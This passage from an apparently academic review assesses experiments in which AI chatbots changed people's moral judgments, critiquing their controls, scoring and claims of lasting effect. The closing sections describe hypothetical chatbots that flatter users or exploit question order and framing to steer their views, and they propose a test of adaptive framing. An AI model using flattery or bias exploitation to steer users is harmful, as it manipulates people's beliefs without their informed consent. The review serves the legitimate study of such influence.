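expected later rating = average + *r* × (first rating − average)

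where *r* is the test-retest correlation. Suppose the average is 5.5 and *r* is 0.66, as in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study. Ratings of 7.5 would then fall to about 6.8 without any persuasion, and ratings of 3.2 would rise to about 4.0. That would be enough to explain the whole lenient shift after two weeks and about half of the strict one.

The average rating stayed steady after unrelated conversations, but this does not rule out regression to the mean, because high ratings that fall and low ratings that rise cancel out. Teng and colleagues therefore split these control ratings into those above 5 and those below 5. Neither set changed significantly over the five minutes, but the ratings that the chatbot had tried to change did. The difference was significant for both stricter judgments (*p* = 0.008) and more lenient ones (*p* = 0.045). Regression to the mean is therefore unlikely to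 explain the immediate effect.

The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Between the end of the conversation and the follow-up, high control ratings fell significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted, but the control ratings may have fallen by a similar amount, only later. Checking this requires comparing the total change from the first rating to the follow-up, which they do not report separately for high and low control ratings.

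The unrelated conversations also don't control for the effect of discussing the case at all. Five minutes of thinking about a scenario might moderate an extreme judgment even if the chatbot argued for neither side. A better experiment would randomize the direction of the argument for every rating.

Teng and colleagues also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because the participants found the persuasive and the unrelated chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. But people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still like that person. It is also unclear what "convincing" means in a conversation about cats and dogs. Asking participants directly whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds would have been a better test.

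In the first experiment of *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 124 people to one of two chatbots. One argued from moral rules, and the other from the overall consequences. Participants first judged 20 dilemmas on their own. A week later, they discussed each one with their chatbot and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone once more. The two groups had similar scores at the start, so regression to the mean should have affected them equally.

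In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act does more good than harm, and in the other half a similar act does not. Comparing the two halves separates people who care about consequences from people who reject harmful acts regardless:

consequence score = *R*₁ − *R*₂

rule score = *R*₂ / (1 − consequence score)

*R*₁ is the share of acts a person rejects when the harm outweighs the good, and *R*₂ is the share they reject when the good outweighs the harm. Someone who rejects 90% of the first kind and 50% of the second has a consequence score of 0.4 and a rule score of about 0.83. Someone who rejects every act has a consequence score of 0 and a rule score of 1.

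Each chatbot moved people towards the principles it argued from. Right after the discussions, the groups differed by a *d* of 0.90 on the rule score and 0.98 on the consequence score. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. This is better evidence of lasting influence than Teng and colleagues provide, but participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some people may have remembered their answers without changing how they would judge a new case.

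A second experiment, with 274 Americans, tested whether the influence extended to politics. Participants who had talked to the rule-based chatbot had higher rule scores than those who had used no chatbot, and people with higher rule scores tended to be less supportive of new policies, such as compulsory vaccination. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the chatbot affected policy views by changing moral outlooks. However, the link between rule scores and policy views is a correlation, and another factor may explain it.

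These experiments randomly assigned which arguments each person heard, and people's judgments moved in the direction their chatbot argued. Changing one's mind after hearing a good argument is not a mistake, and the considerations a chatbot raises may be morally relevant. But people heard those considerations rather than opposing ones because of random assignment, which is morally irrelevant.

### Verdicts with and without reasons

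In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) tested whether people follow an AI system's moral verdicts when it gives no reasons. In Russia, 165 participants judged 18 dilemmas similar to the trolley cases. A control group answered alone. Another group joined a video call in which six actors gave identical answers. The rest heard what they believed was an AI system, which gave either just its answer or its answer with a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to saving more lives. In 12 of the dilemmas, the answers participants heard went against what people usually say.

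The supposed AI system was a set of recordings in a robotic voice, which an assistant played at the right moments. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to a verdict they attribute to AI, but not what verdict an actual system would produce.

Venerina and colleagues measured conformity as the distance between participants' answers and a set of reference answers, so lower scores mean more conformity. The average score was 1.12 for the group with the actors, 1.23 for the group with the AI that gave reasons, and 1.56 for the group with the AI that gave none. Adding reasons made a large difference (*d* = 0.80). The AI with reasons did not differ significantly from the actors, but with only about 40 people per group, this does not show that the two were equally influential.

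The scoring is also unclear. The paper derives the reference answers from the control group, yet treats closeness to them as conformity to the actors or the AI. If the reference was what people answer when alone, lower scores would mean less conformity and the result would be reversed. Presumably the reference was the opposite, unusual answer, but the paper should state this. The main comparison also leaves out the control group, so it does not show whether an AI verdict without reasons has any influence.

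Participants gave their answers aloud and also wrote them down privately. In the group with the actors, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% for the AI with reasons and 0.8% for the AI without. Many people apparently went along with the actors only in public. Venerina and colleagues conclude that the AI's reasons changed people's real opinions. This is plausible, but they did not ask participants again later.

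It is also unclear whether the reasons persuaded people or just made the AI sound like an expert. In interviews, one participant said the AI had pointed out that a case was ambiguous. Another thought the AI knew more about morality than they did, because it had the basic principles built in. Researchers could test this by having the AI give an irrelevant reason of the same length. If that worked as well as a good reason, people would be deferring to the AI's apparent expertise.

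### Persuasion, flattery and exploiting biases

Suppose a developer builds a chatbot to make people disapprove of turning the trolley in Switch. The chatbot could offer a relevant reason, such as that the man on the side track would have been safe if nobody had intervened. It could flatter users by praising their integrity whenever they expressed doubt. Or it could exploit a bias by asking about Push first, after which users would tend to judge Switch more harshly without hearing any argument about it.

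One way to tell these apart is to ask whether the user would still endorse the change after learning what caused it. A user who learns that the chatbot mentioned the man's safety to influence them can still consider whether it is a good point. But if the chatbot would have praised any doubt they expressed, its praise gives them no reason to keep their new opinion. Neither does the order of the cases, unless Push drew their attention to something that matters in Switch. Knowing about an influence may not remove it, though, as the experiment with warning banners suggests for flattery.

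The three can overlap in practice. Teng and colleagues' chatbot raised relevant considerations, but only those that favoured its side. This resembles the one-sided descriptions in DeKay's experiment. The flattering replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were also less likely to mention the other person's perspective. Neither study separated the effect of what the chatbot said from that of what it left out.

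In randomized experiments, AI systems have changed people's moral judgments both by giving reasons and by flattering them. The best evidence comes from Lyu and colleagues for reasons and from Cheng and colleagues for flattery. None of these experiments tested whether an AI system can shift moral judgments by deliberately using framing, order or outcome effects. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary comes closest in method, because it found and exploited regularities in people's choices, but those choices were not moral ones. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) investigates whether framing effects appear in conversations and whether language models can predict individual people's choices. Such predictions could help a system decide which frame to use on each person, but the study does not test steering people's choices, and it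 does not concern moral judgment.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give a chatbot a fixed set of accurate case descriptions and let it choose only their order and wording. They would randomly assign it the goal of making people approve or disapprove of turning the trolley, and compare the results with those of a chatbot that chose order and wording at random. The chatbot with a goal would probably have some effect, since even a fixed order can change ratings of Switch. The comparison should therefore also include a questionnaire that always uses the most effective known order, to show whether adapting to each person adds to the chatbot's influence.
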